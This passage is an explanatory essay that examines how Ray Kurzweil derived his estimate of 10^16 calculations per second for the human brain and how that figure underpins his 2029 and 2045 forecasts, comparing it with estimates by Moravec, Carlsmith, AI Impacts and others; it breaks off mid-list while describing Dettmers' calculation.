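# Kurzweil's 10^16 calculations per second: the brain estimate and the singularity dates built on it

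## What the figure measures and how it enters the forecast

Ray Kurzweil is an American inventor who developed speech recognition software in the 1980s and later became one of the best-known forecasters of artificial intelligence. In 1999, according to TIME, he predicted that computers would match human intelligence in every domain by 2029, while leading researchers expected this to take much longer. He set out his reasoning at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), where he estimated that a computer needs about 10^16 calculations per second and 10^13 bits of memory to do what a human brain does.

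The number 10^16 is ten million billion. Kurzweil put a 2005 personal computer at a little over 10^9 calculations per second, so matching one brain would take roughly ten million of them. He combined the estimate with the falling price of computing to reach three dates: about 2020 for brain-scale hardware at $1,000, 2029 for human-level AI, and 2045 for what he calls the Singularity. He repeated the last two dates in a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘The Singularity Is Nearer,’ Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), and a Hungarian news item of September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, reports that he still stands by them.

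### Counting calculations in a brain

The human brain contains roughly 100 billion neurons. A neuron receives signals mostly through branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across its membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical spike down a long fibre called the axon. The axon leads to synapses, the neuron's junctions with other cells, where the spike can release chemicals that cross a narrow gap and push the next neuron's voltage up or down. The strength of this push differs between synapses and changes with past activity on both sides. Kurzweil estimates about a thousand connections per neuron, or 10^14 in all.

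This process has no built-in unit of calculation. Engineers can count a computer's operations because they built the machine around a fixed list of them. The standard unit for today's AI hardware is FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two numbers that the machine stores as a string of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. Kurzweil's unit, calculations per second or cps, is looser. In chapter 3 he applies it to ordinary machine instructions, to the projected speed of IBM's Blue Gene/L supercomputer and to changes of state among the atoms of a stone.

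In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) collected many brain estimates in different units and did not try to work out how those units compare with FLOP/s. Treating one calculation as one floating-point operation is therefore a convention, though it probably does little harm for numbers this rough. Besides speed, a computer needs enough memory to store the information and a fast enough way to move it, or the parts that do the arithmetic sit idle.

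Kurzweil gives his brain estimates only to the nearest order of magnitude, or factor of ten, so 10^14 and 10^16 are two orders apart. Much larger gaps go unremarked in this subject. In 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that he had assumed "about a trillion" calculations per second for human performance. That is 10^12, four orders of magnitude below the figure in his book, though it may have been a slip of the tongue, since he gave the same date of 2029.

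Kurzweil's example of a stone shows how much a count depends on what is counted. A kilogram of rock holds about 10^25 atoms in constant motion, and he puts their activity at about 10^42 cps. The rock can also serve as a very poor computer, since dropping it shows how long an object takes to fall from that height. He rates this use at perhaps 1 cps. To choose between such numbers, Kurzweil adopts an "equivalence principle": if two methods give the same result, he credits both with only the computation used by the method that needs less. Under this rule, the brain figure is the computation needed by the most efficient program that would produce the same results as a brain, whatever goes on in the tissue. Finding a more efficient program would lower the figure.

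Carlsmith makes a similar point with the analogy of building a brick version of a steel bridge. Studying the steel bridge might convince you that 100,000 bricks would be enough, but it wouldn't tell you the smallest number that would work, and the question of how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to has no clear answer. A number for the brain likewise makes most sense as an amount of computing that would be enough, given the right software. That amount depends heavily on how closely the copy must follow the original. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, whose 2008 estimates Carlsmith cites, put a real-time brain emulation at 10^15 FLOP/s if it models whole populations of neurons and at 10^43 if it follows the random behaviour of single molecules.

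### Imitating the function or the neurons

Kurzweil's choice lies near the bottom of that range, and his reason can be illustrated with the pancreas, which keeps blood sugar within bounds by releasing insulin. When he was writing, researchers were testing implants that measure blood glucose and release insulin in controlled amounts. Such a device does this part of the organ's work without imitating its cells, and Kurzweil sees no need for it to imitate them.

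The figure of 10^16 cps is Kurzweil's estimate for functional simulation, which reproduces what a brain region does without copying each neuron in it. He estimates that neuron-level simulation, which models individual neurons and their connections, would take about 10^19 cps, a thousand times more. He thinks the extra detail may be necessary for "uploading" a particular person, which means capturing that person's memories, skills and personality in a machine. He considers functional simulation enough to reproduce human pattern recognition, intellect and emotional intelligence in general.

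The pancreas is an easy case, however, because physiologists know what an insulin pump has to achieve, and a designer can check the device against that. No such specification exists for most of the brain. Carlsmith writes that outside the sensory and motor periphery, we do not know what task most neural circuits perform, which makes it very hard to say which models of them are adequate.

Kurzweil offers a partial answer in chapter 4, where he argues that the working of a whole brain region is often simpler to describe than that of one neuron. He compares this to a computer, whose behaviour can be described in a few pages on its instruction set, without the physics of its transistors. He seems right that a short description can exist, but finding it from the outside is harder, even for a computer. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used analogues of standard neuroscientific methods to study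 a simulated 6502 microprocessor, a chip whose every part they could observe and manipulate. Carlsmith reports that the methods revealed interesting structure in the data but did not meaningfully explain how the chip processes information.

### The Turing test and the Singularity

Kurzweil uses the Turing test to define human-level AI, one of the forecast's two end points. In this test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge holds typed conversations with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. In chapter 1, Kurzweil describes a pass as a sign of "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". His list of human abilities in chapter 4 includes musical and artistic aptitude, creativity, an appropriate response to emotion and physical movement through the world. A demanding judge could test several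 of these by typing, but hardly the movement.

In mathematics, 1/x has a singularity at zero because its value grows without limit as x approaches zero. Physicists use the same term for the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil uses it for a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He says that the growth rates would stay finite and that the change would look like a rupture only to people who had not enhanced their own minds.

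In the 1960s, I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion" in which machines design still better machines and leave human intelligence far behind. Kurzweil also expects machines to improve themselves, but he makes the merger of people with their technology central, and chapter 3 describes the Singularity as an expansion of human intelligence by a factor of trillions. Because he ties that expansion to an amount of computing, he can estimate its year from the price curve for computing.

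### The chain from 10^16 to 2045

In outline the argument has four links.

1. **A brain figure.** Kurzweil scales up estimates for a few brain regions, gets 10^14 to 10^15 cps for the whole brain, and settles on 10^16.
2. **A price curve.** The computing speed that a dollar buys has grown exponentially for decades. If the growth continues, $1,000 buys 10^16 cps by around 2020.
3. **A software lag.** The programs that reproduce the brain's functions take about a decade longer than the hardware, and a machine passes the Turing test by 2029.
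4. **A comparison with all human brains.** Ten billion people at 10^16 cps each make 10^26 cps. By the mid-2040s $1,000 buys that much. With spending on computing at $10^12 a year, people would buy a billion such units annually, or a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil therefore dates the Singularity to 2045.

Kurzweil briefly described the hardware part of the forecast in Forbes in August 2005, in an item now in The Kurzweil Library as *Long Live AI* (2005). He said that the hardware was on the way and the controversy had moved to the algorithms.

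Little of this chain of reasoning is measurement. People had measured the past prices and speeds of computers, had approximate counts of brain cells, and knew how much computation a handful of programs needed to imitate small pieces of the nervous system. Extrapolating from those programs to a whole brain assumes that the rest of the brain is like those pieces. The final increase to 10^16 is a judgement by Kurzweil, who calls it a more conservative figure given the early stage of brain research.

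The price curve is the best supported part of the argument because it extrapolates from a long series of data. Kurzweil expects it to continue because of his law of accelerating returns, the claim that information technologies improve exponentially because each generation helps to build the next. His chart reaches 10^16 cps in 2025, but he also uses some judgement here and chooses an earlier date, about 2020, by counting on specialised chips and the idle capacity of computers on the Internet.

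Kurzweil is more candid about software than his critics sometimes allow. In chapter 4 he writes that "the hardware computational capacity is necessary but not sufficient" and calls the software of intelligence even more critical. He expects that software to come from reverse engineering the brain. By his account, brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and working models of brain regions closely followed the data. Critics doubt that understanding grows as fast as data does.

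*Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a step-by-step reconstruction of the argument by the research group AI Impacts, notes that Kurzweil never compares the pace of this software progress with that of hardware or expresses it in years. The ten-year lag between the $1,000 hardware and the software is therefore a judgement rather than a result calculated from a curve. The lag also varies within the book. In chapter 1 he predicts effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, about five years after the hardware, while in chapter 3 he allows about ten.

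The figure of 10^16 estimates running compute, the operations per second needed to use a finished system. It leaves out training compute. Modern AI systems acquire their software through training, in which a computer repeatedly runs the system on examples and adjusts it, and training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Carlsmith uses the example of ResNet-152, a program that classifies images. It needs about 10^10 operations to classify one picture, but training it took about 10^19, a billion times as many. A machine that could run a brain-like program might therefore be much too weak to produce one.

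Kurzweil knew the difference from experience. Chapter 4 describes how one of his companies spent years teaching a single research computer to recognise continuous speech, after which any other computer could load the result in seconds. This counts in his favour, because the training has to be done only once, but he included no figure for it in the forecast.

The 2045 date depends on further extrapolation and a choice of threshold. By Kurzweil's numbers, the computing hardware produced worldwide in a year will match the capacity of all human brains combined in the early 2030s. He does not call this the Singularity because he thinks it is not yet a profound expansion of intelligence. He places the Singularity in 2045, when he projects that a year's hardware will have a billion times that capacity. AI Impacts finds it unclear why matching all human brains would not be disruptive enough, and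 the choice of a billion does not follow from the arithmetic.

Kurzweil also changes what the brain figure means in his forecast for 2045. It starts as the amount of computing that would be enough to imitate a brain. When he compares machines with humanity, he treats it as the amount of computing a brain contains. He adds it up over ten billion brains and divides the computing power of the world's machines by the total. He even describes the resulting 10^26 cps of biological civilisation as "poorly utilized". But an estimate of what a computer needs to imitate a brain doesn't measure computing inside the brain.

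## Three brain regions scaled up to a whole brain

In chapter 3 Kurzweil derives the brain figure from programs that imitate three parts of the nervous system: the image-processing layer of the retina, the regions that locate sounds, and a patch of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. He scales up all three in the same way. If a program needs C calculations per second to do a region's job, and the region makes up a fraction f of the brain, the whole brain needs C/f calculations per second. Carlsmith calls this the functional method.

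The result is too low if the program does only part of the region's job. It also depends on how one measures f, because a region can hold a large share of the brain's neurons but a small share of its weight. Dividing by f assumes that the rest of the brain needs as much computing per gram, or per neuron, as the region does.

### Edges and motion in the retina

The retina estimate comes from *Rise of the Robots*, an article by the roboticist Hans Moravec in the December 1999 issue of Scientific American. The retina is a patch of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, about two centimetres across and half a millimetre thick. Most of it consists of light-sensing cells, but a layer a tenth of a millimetre thick processes the image before signals go to the brain. Moravec treats this layer as a detector of motion and of edges, the boundaries between light and dark. It covers about a million small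 patches of the image, each with its own optic nerve fibre, and makes about ten detections per patch every second.

Moravec had worked on robot vision for decades, and he knew from experience that efficient software needs at least 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or a motion. The rest is arithmetic:

1. A million patches at ten detections a second make 10^7 detections per second.
2. At 100 instructions each, that is 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
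3. The brain weighs about 1,500 grams and the retina's processing layer 0.02 grams, so the brain is 75,000 times heavier.
4. Multiplying 10^9 by 75,000 gives 7.5 × 10^13, which Moravec rounds to 10^14 instructions per second.

Kurzweil repeats this calculation almost unchanged, but "at least" 100 instructions becomes "about one hundred". A year after the article, Moravec put the number at a few hundred in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000). The rate of ten detections a second is also open to question. According to Carlsmith, Moravec chose it because people cannot tell separate frames apart at higher speeds, but acknowledged that they notice flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. Higher figures like these could raise the result several times over, which matters little for an estimate to the nearest factor of ten.

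The step from the retina to the whole brain is much less secure, and Moravec called it "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". It assumes that neurons throughout the brain do about as much work as those in the visual system. Moravec wrote on the website Edge that this seems to be the case, although most of the brain remains mysterious. He added that imitating the brain in finer detail, with each neuron represented separately, would need more computing, "maybe a lot".

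Moravec's estimate is for a coarse simulation of the brain. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) rates animals and machines by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic their behaviour, whatever goes on inside them. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, another part of the same book, he divides 10^14 instructions per second among 100 billion neurons and gets 1,000 instructions per second for each. He thinks this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses in a second. The figure instead assumes very efficient programs that imitate what about a thousand neurons do together. Programmers had found such shortcuts for detecting edges and motion, but not for most of what the brain does.

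### Locating sounds

Lloyd Watts, the founder of the company Audience, built a functional simulation of successive stages of human hearing. One use was separating voices in a teleconference. To do this, the software measures cues such as the tiny delay between a sound's arrival at one sensor and at another. People use the same delay between their two ears to tell where a sound comes from.

Kurzweil reports Watts's estimate that locating sounds as well as a person does would take 10^11 cps. He adds that the regions of the auditory cortex that do this hold "at least 0.1 percent" of the brain's neurons. Dividing 10^11 by 0.001 gives 10^14 cps for the whole brain.

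Kurzweil says the three regions hold "at least" 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so 10^14 cps is the most the whole brain could need by this calculation. If the regions hold 1%, the figure falls to 10^13. Yet he treats 10^14 as a ballpark estimate of the same kind as Moravec's.

Even the ceiling of 10^14 holds only if the program does the work of the neurons Kurzweil counts. In his fuller description of Watts's model in chapter 4, arrival times are compared in the medial superior olive, a small group of cells in the brainstem, well below the cortex. If the tissue that does the program's work holds less than 0.1% of the brain's neurons, the estimate rises above 10^14.

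The 10^11 figure is hard to check. Kurzweil cites two of Watts's papers and a patent application nearby but gives no reference for this number. It is also about a hundred times what he says a personal computer could do in 2005, so it looks like Watts's projection of what human-level performance would need, and probably not a measurement of his software.

### Learning to blink

For the cerebellum, Kurzweil mentions a University of Texas project that simulated 10^4 neurons and needed about 10^8 cps. That is about 10^4 cps per neuron, and multiplying by 10^11 neurons gives about 10^15 cps for the whole brain.

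Kurzweil names no researchers at this point, but his description fits a model he discusses in chapter 4, by Javier Medina, Michael Mauk and their colleagues, who published results from it in 2000. The model contained 10,000 granule cells, the smallest and most numerous neurons in the cerebellum. It also had 900 Golgi cells, 500 mossy fibre cells, 20 of the large Purkinje cells that carry most of the cerebellum's output, and 6 cells of the nucleus beneath them. A computer connected the cells through about 300,000 synapses, following rules and constraints rather than a fixed wiring diagram.

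The researchers tested the model on a classic learning experiment in which a person hears a tone and feels a puff of air on the eyelid, which makes the eye close. After 100 to 200 such pairings, the person blinks at the tone alone. If the tone then comes many times without the puff, the response fades. After the researchers tuned various parameters, the simulation matched the results from people and animals reasonably well. When they removed parts of the simulated network, its performance changed in much the same way as that of rabbits with damage to the cerebellum.

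This is good evidence that the model is partly right about the circuit, though learning one reflex is a small part of what the cerebellum does. Kurzweil's list of its functions includes balance, coordinating movement and anticipating the results of actions. Researchers in Texas later built a much larger version, which also learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. That gives some support to Kurzweil's view that the cerebellum applies one type of computation to many kinds of input.

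The Texas model is an odd choice for this list, however. Kurzweil introduces all three estimates as functional simulations, but in chapter 4 he contrasts this cerebellum model with Watts's software because the model does reproduce individual neurons and connections. In one way this helps his case, since a model with separate neurons still comes to only 10^15 cps for a whole brain, far below the 10^19 that he gives as an upper bound for neuron-level simulation. The model's neurons must be very simple, since each needs only 10^4 cps, against the 10^8 that the upper bound implies. The experiment could not show whether such simple neurons would be enough for harder tasks than blinking.

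### The margin between 10^15 and 10^16

The three results are 10^14, 10^14 and 10^15 calculations per second. Kurzweil's final figure of 10^16 is ten times the largest and a hundred times the other two. It is conservative in that a higher estimate means a later date for brain-scale hardware.

The increase is a safety margin. Adding one was sensible because a program that leaves out some of a region's work makes the total too low. But the size of the margin should depend on how wrong the estimates could be, and Kurzweil doesn't try to work that out. He seems to regard 10^16 as generous, since he later writes that 10^14 to 10^16 cps is likely to be enough for all the brain's functions.

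### Weight, neurons or synapses

Kurzweil says he would not want to rely on any single calculation, but that the similar answers from different regions corroborate the approach. The argument is weak because he scales the retina by weight and the other two regions by number of neurons. If an eye, an ear and a patch of cerebellum all turned out to need about the same computing per neuron, it would be more plausible that the rest of the brain does too.

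Scaling up from the retina by neuron count instead of weight lowers the whole-brain estimate from about 10^14 to 10^12. Moravec gives the retina about 100 million neurons, against 100 billion in the brain, so the brain is 1,000 times larger by neuron count, compared with 75,000 times by weight. The 100 million include the light-sensing cells, which Moravec leaves out of his figure of 0.02 grams for the retina's weight. Without those cells, the neuron ratio is closer to 10,000 and the estimate is about 10^13.

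Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he himself scaled the retina up by neuron count in the mid-1980s and got 10^13 operations per second for the brain. He later switched to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised his estimate to 10^14. Scaling by volume gives nearly the same result as scaling by weight.

Moravec and Anders Sandberg argued in 1998 about whether to scale from the retina to the brain by volume, in an exchange that Carlsmith summarises. Sandberg objected that the two tissues differ too much in structure for this, and he preferred to count neurons. Moravec replied that the retina is under pressure to pack in small neurons, and that the brain can divide the same energy and material among more or fewer cells. He therefore considered the mass of tissue a better guide to its computing than the number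 of cells. Neither measure is clearly right, but scaling by volume implies that the average neuron in the brain performs about 1,000 instructions per second and the average neuron in the retina about 10, a hundredfold difference.

This is how Kurzweil's three estimates compare when all of them use neuron counts:

| Region | Computing for the region (cps) | Neurons in the region | cps per neuron | Whole brain by neuron count | Kurzweil's result |
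|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10^9 | 10^7 to 10^8 | 10 to 100 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^14 |
| Sound location | 10^11 | at least 10^8 | at most 1,000 | at most 10^14 | 10^14 |
| Cerebellum | 10^8 | 10^4 | 10,000 | 10^15 | 10^15 |

The gap between the lowest and the highest estimate is now a factor of 100 to 1,000, where Kurzweil had a factor of ten.

Scaling the cerebellum by weight instead still gives a whole-brain estimate nearly a hundred times the retina estimate scaled the same way. Carlsmith puts the cerebellum at about 69 billion neurons, roughly 80% of the brain's total, but only about 10% of its mass. At 10^4 cps per neuron, the cerebellum would need 7 × 10^14 cps, and scaling up by mass gives 7 × 10^15 for the whole brain. Moravec's reason for preferring weight applies here too, since Kurzweil describes granule cells as the smallest neurons and says they are very tightly packed.

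Scaling by synapse count gives a similar gap. The Texas model used about 330 cps for each of its 300,000 synapses. At that rate, the 10^14 connections Kurzweil assumes for the brain would need 3 × 10^16 cps, more than his final estimate of 10^16. Carlsmith cites a count of about a billion synapses in the retina, though with some doubt about its origin. If the retina performs 10^9 cps, that is 1 cps per synapse, or 10^14 cps for the whole brain.

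So the cerebellum estimate is roughly 100 to 1,000 times the retina estimate, whichever measure is used for both. They come within a factor of ten only because Kurzweil scales up the retina by weight, which gives a fairly high result, and the cerebellum by number of neurons, which gives the lowest of its three results. There is no sign that he chose the measures to make the estimates agree. He took the retina calculation unchanged from Moravec, and a neuron count was the obvious way to scale up a model with a known number of neurons.

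The neuron count also makes the cerebellum estimate less of an extrapolation to the whole brain than it appears. About 80% of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, so about 80% of the 10^15 cps is for the cerebellum. The cerebral cortex, which does most of what people call thinking, accounts for less than a fifth.

The estimates still give Kurzweil some support, because even with a 1,000-fold spread they suggest that imitating these regions does not take astronomical amounts of computing. Carlsmith also lists two similar totals from other people. Ralph Merkle made a retina calculation like Moravec's in 1989 and got 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second. In 2019, Eric Drexler compared the brain with programs for image recognition, speech recognition and translation and judged 10^15 FLOP/s to be enough. But all these estimates assume that the rest of the brain resembles the part or skill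 that someone has managed to imitate. If that is wrong, all of them are wrong, so their agreement does not show that the assumption is right.

### What the programs leave out

The retina does more than detect edges and motion. Carlsmith notes that it can anticipate the path of a moving object, signal when an expected flash does not appear, adapt to a huge range of light levels and suppress vision while the eye jumps. Kurzweil himself describes some of this variety in chapter 4, citing a 2001 study in which Frank Werblin and Botond Roska found ten to twelve separate output channels in the optic nerve. One channel carries only edges, for example, and another only large areas of uniform colour.

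Later models of the retina need far more computing than Moravec's programs. They are neural networks, programs that learn from examples, and they predict the firing of ganglion cells, the neurons whose fibres make up the optic nerve. In 2019 Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained one on the responses of salamander cells to natural scenes. Its predictions had a correlation above 0.7 with the real responses, compared with 0.8 for the cells' own reliability. In 2017 Batty and colleagues trained a different network on primate cells, and it captured about 80% of the variation that a model could explain.

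Carlsmith roughly estimates that these networks need 10^7 and 10^8 FLOP/s per ganglion cell, while Moravec's figures imply 1,000 calculations per second per cell. With a million ganglion cells, a whole retina would need 10^13 or 10^14 FLOP/s instead of 10^9. Scaling up to the whole brain then gives a range of 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s, depending on which network is used and how size is measured.

These figures are for a different task from Moravec's, so they shouldn't be treated as corrections of his number. A program that predicts a cell's exact firing may have to reproduce details that make no difference to what an animal sees. The researchers were also aiming for accuracy and had little reason to keep their networks small. The salamander network used about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s on a black-and-white image of 50 by 50 pixels. Carlsmith notes that an efficient image classifier can process ten colour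 images a second, each 224 by 224 pixels, with about half as much computation. The computer scientist Barak Pearlmutter told him that he expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate, and Carlsmith would be surprised if the retina's other functions multiplied the computation needed by 10,000 or more.

In note 37 to chapter 3, Kurzweil concedes that Moravec developed his vision methods without using biological models, and that people noticed the similarities to the eye only afterwards. He argues that this doesn't matter because the programs re-create what the neural tissue accomplishes, so the computation they need is the right quantity to scale up. This is a fair reply to the objection that a robot does not see the way an eye does. It doesn't address the missing functions, because it assumes that the programs do the same job as the tissue.

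In the same notes, Kurzweil discloses that he had invested in Seegrid, Moravec's robotics company, and sat on its board, and that he had advised Watts's company, Audience. These ties matter most for the figure of 10^11 cps for locating sounds, because readers have only Watts's estimate and Kurzweil's report of it to rely on. They are not evidence that the estimates are wrong.

### How far the cortex resembles the three regions

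The functional method can only start from regions that someone already understands, so the parts of the brain that people had imitated by 2005 were not a random sample. Kurzweil quotes a passage in which Watts explains that a modeller must start at the sensors, "where the real system is well-understood", and work inward. Kurzweil considers the cerebellum relatively well understood because its wiring is simple and uniform, and he calls the cerebral cortex the least understood part of the brain. The regions that are already understood may also be the ones that need the least computation to imitate.

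Carlsmith lists several reasons to doubt that the retina is typical of the brain. It probably changes less with experience than the rest of the brain, its neurons have fewer connections, and signals mostly pass through it in one direction, with less of the feedback found in the cortex. It also has to fit inside the eye and let light through. He finds the difference in learning especially striking, since a program that only detects edges includes no computation for learning.

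Not all of these differences mean that the cortex needs more computing. In his exchange with Sandberg, Moravec argued that vision is so important to survival that evolution has probably packed more computation into the retina than into average brain tissue. In that case, scaling up from the retina would overestimate the brain's computation. Several retina specialists whom Carlsmith interviewed were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from the retina.

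The cerebellum is a doubtful guide to the cortex for another reason. Doctors have described a very small number of people with no cerebellum, and according to some of these reports, their intelligence was only mildly affected, if at all. Other patients have severe impairments, and Carlsmith does not think a brain estimate can simply leave out the cerebellum. Still, if a person can think fairly well without a cerebellum, the computation needed to imitate it may be a poor measure of the computation needed to imitate thought.

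Carlsmith also applies the functional method to the visual cortex. He compares it with neural networks that sort images into 1,000 categories about as accurately as people do. Researchers have used the internal activity of such networks to predict the firing of neurons in the visual cortex of monkeys. The predictions were among the best anyone had made, but they account for only about half of the explainable variation. It is also unclear how much of the visual cortex's work consists of classifying images.

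Carlsmith takes the comparison as weak evidence that his overall range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s is not much too low. That range includes Kurzweil's 10^16, but Carlsmith bases it mainly on the signals that pass between neurons. He gives less weight to estimates scaled up from a region, because it is uncertain what computation would fully replicate the region's functions, what the visual cortex is doing, and how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He gives even less weight to the high figures from the newer retina models.

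## Synapse counts, neuron complexity and Kurzweil's other brain figures

Kurzweil derived almost the same brain figure in 1992, by counting the connections between neurons, as he supports with regional estimates in 2005. Carlsmith also relies mainly on counts of this kind, so it matters how they work and where they can go wrong.

### One calculation per connection

Kurzweil (1992) estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence: Building a Brain*, a column for *Library Journal*. He multiplied about 10^11 neurons by about 1,000 connections each to get 10^14 connections, all working at once, then multiplied that by 200 calculations per second for each connection.

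Kurzweil repeated the count with the same inputs in his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), in a passage that Carlsmith quotes. He again credited the brain with 20 million billion calculations per second in *The Singularity*, a piece for the website Edge from about 2001.

In the 1992 column, a calculation means one update of one connection in a neural network. The computer multiplies a signal by the strength of the connection and adds the result to the receiving neuron's total. Kurzweil compares the brain with the Ricoh RN100, a machine built for this job, which could update 128 million connections per second. By that measure the brain was about 150 million times faster, and he expected a personal neural computer to match the brain's speed in 2012.

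That comparison used the same unit on both sides. In the later versions, Kurzweil instead compares 2 × 10^16 with the general speed of a $1,000 computer. An ordinary computer needs several instructions to fetch the numbers for a connection, multiply them and store the result, so the later comparison somewhat overstates the computer's relative speed. The difference is probably within the margin of error of such a rough count.

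### Two meanings of 10^16

Kurzweil uses the count of 10^14 connections again in chapter 3 of the 2005 book, but for a different purpose. He gives each connection a reset time of five milliseconds before it can carry another signal. This allows 200 signals per second per connection, or 2 × 10^16 in total, which he rounds to 10^16 "synaptic transactions" per second.

Next he allows 1,000 calculations per signal, because he no longer thinks one is enough for a detailed copy. Signals that arrive together on the same dendrite can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects, and a program has to calculate these interactions. The total becomes 10^19 cps, his upper bound for neuron-level simulation.

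Kurzweil took the factor of 1,000 from published models of single neurons. In note 41 to chapter 3, he calls it a reasonable upper bound and says most simulations use considerably less. He also quotes a message there from the neuroscientist Tomaso Poggio, who compares a neuron to a chip with the equivalent of thousands of logic gates. So Kurzweil knew in 2005 that a neuron might do much more than add up its inputs.

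Kurzweil therefore uses 10^16 for two different quantities within a few paragraphs. The first is his estimate of the brain's calculations per second, which he gets by adding a safety margin to the estimates based on brain regions. The second is the number of signals that cross synapses each second, and he estimates that a faithful simulation might need 1,000 calculations per signal.

The match confirms very little, even though Kurzweil's 1999 book counted each signal as one calculation. The regional estimates stop at 10^15 without the safety margin, and the synapse count is also much lower without the rate of 200 signals per second. Kurzweil doesn't mention his older figure when he chooses the margin, and there is no way to tell whether it influenced him.

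Kurzweil later conflated the two methods. In his 2008 Scientific American article *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine*, he put the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second and attributed the estimate to brain regions that researchers had already simulated. But the number comes from the synapse count, and his estimates from the simulated regions had been 20 to 200 times lower.

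### How often neurons fire

Kurzweil's neuron count has held up well. Carlsmith cites a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues of about 86 billion, give or take 8 billion. The number of connections is less certain, and his figure of 1,000 per neuron looks low. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar uses 240 trillion synapses, or about 2,800 per neuron, and Ralph Merkle used 10^15, which would be over 11,000 per neuron.

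The rate of 200 signals per second is the weak point. A reset time of five milliseconds tells us how fast a connection could work if it never rested, and Kurzweil applies this maximum to every connection in the brain all the time. It is like estimating a country's traffic from the number of cars its roads could hold. The average rate is what the count needs, and other people who have made the same kind of estimate mostly use far lower values:

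| Estimate | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Signals per second in the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom (1998) | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 × 10^16 |
| Kurzweil (1992, 1999) | 10^14 | 200 | 2 × 10^16 |
| Merkle (1989) | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 |
| Sarpeshkar (2010) | 2.4 × 10^14 | 5 | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| Tegmark (2017) | 10^15 | 1 | 10^15 |
| Sarpeshkar's synapses at 1 per second | 2.4 × 10^14 | 1 | 2.4 × 10^14 |
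| Kurzweil's synapses at 1 per second | 10^14 | 1 | 10^14 |

The inputs for the first five rows come from Carlsmith's literature review, where he says many of the average rates seem too high to him. At one signal per second, the total is between 10^14 and 10^15, 20 to 200 times lower than Kurzweil's. Kurzweil and Merkle both arrive at roughly 10^16 only because Kurzweil assumes a tenth as many synapses firing twenty times as often.

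Some evidence supports the lower rates. Merkle also made an estimate from the brain's energy supply, which limits how many signals it can send because each signal uses a certain amount of energy for each stretch of axon it travels. Carlsmith reports that this gave about 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second, a fifth of Merkle's direct count. AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* gives a range of 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14. With 240 trillion synapses, that range implies an average of roughly 0.1 to 3 signals per synapse per second.

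The lower rate also reduces Kurzweil's upper bound. If he is right that a signal takes up to 1,000 calculations, then 2.4 × 10^14 signals per second need up to 2.4 × 10^17 cps, about forty times less than his 10^19.

Kurzweil could reply that the amount of computation needn't depend on the firing rate, because a simple program recalculates every connection at fixed intervals, whether or not a signal has arrived. With an interval of five milliseconds, it updates each connection 200 times per second. Sandberg and Bostrom counted this way in 2008 for a network of spiking neurons. Carlsmith lists their inputs as 10^15 elements, 10 operations each and 1,000 time steps per second. These multiply to 10^19, although Sandberg and Bostrom's published figure is 10^18.

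But this is a reason for a careful programmer to skip the silent connections, and the question is how much computing would be enough. Skipping them requires a computer to send signals between scattered places in its memory, and machines that are fast at arithmetic can be slow at this. AI Impacts compared brains and computers on that ability, using a benchmark that measures how many links of a large network a machine can follow per second. The best supercomputer on the benchmark at the time, Sequoia, followed 2.3 × 10^13 links per second, and AI Impacts estimated that the brain was somewhere between equally fast and thirty times faster.

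AI Impacts also converted its result into FLOP/s. The computers it looked at had roughly 600 FLOP/s of arithmetic speed for each link they followed per second. Carlsmith reports that if the same ratio held for brains, the brain would come to between 10^16 and 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. So a count that uses low firing rates can still match or exceed Kurzweil's figure. The converted figure estimates how large a conventional computer might have to be to move the brain's signals around, though much of its arithmetic speed could go unused. Carlsmith says the method may be informative but did not vet it.

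### What a single neuron may compute

All these counts treat a neuron as a device that adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. Critics object that real neurons do much more. When enough signals arrive close together on one branch of a dendrite, the branch can produce its own spike. This dendritic spike strengthens the signals in neighbouring branches and may make the whole cell fire. The neuron's output therefore depends on which inputs arrive together and where, not only on their total.

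Tim Dettmers, a deep learning researcher, based a long critique of Kurzweil on this in 2015. He writes that biologists had known of dendritic spikes for some years, but that their instruments only became good enough in 2013 to show that the spikes matter for processing information. In the visual system, for example, dendritic spikes are sensitive to an object's orientation. Dettmers compares a neuron to a small convolutional network, a kind of neural network that moves small grids of adjustable numbers, called filters, across an image to pick out features.

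He arrives at 1.075 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, about 100,000 times Kurzweil's brain figure. His calculation concentrates on two types of cell in the cerebellum:

- **Granule cells.** There are 50 billion of them, with about 15 inputs each. Dettmers represents a cell's dendrites by a filter of 3 × 4 × 5 numbers, for three branches on each of four dendrites over five steps in time.
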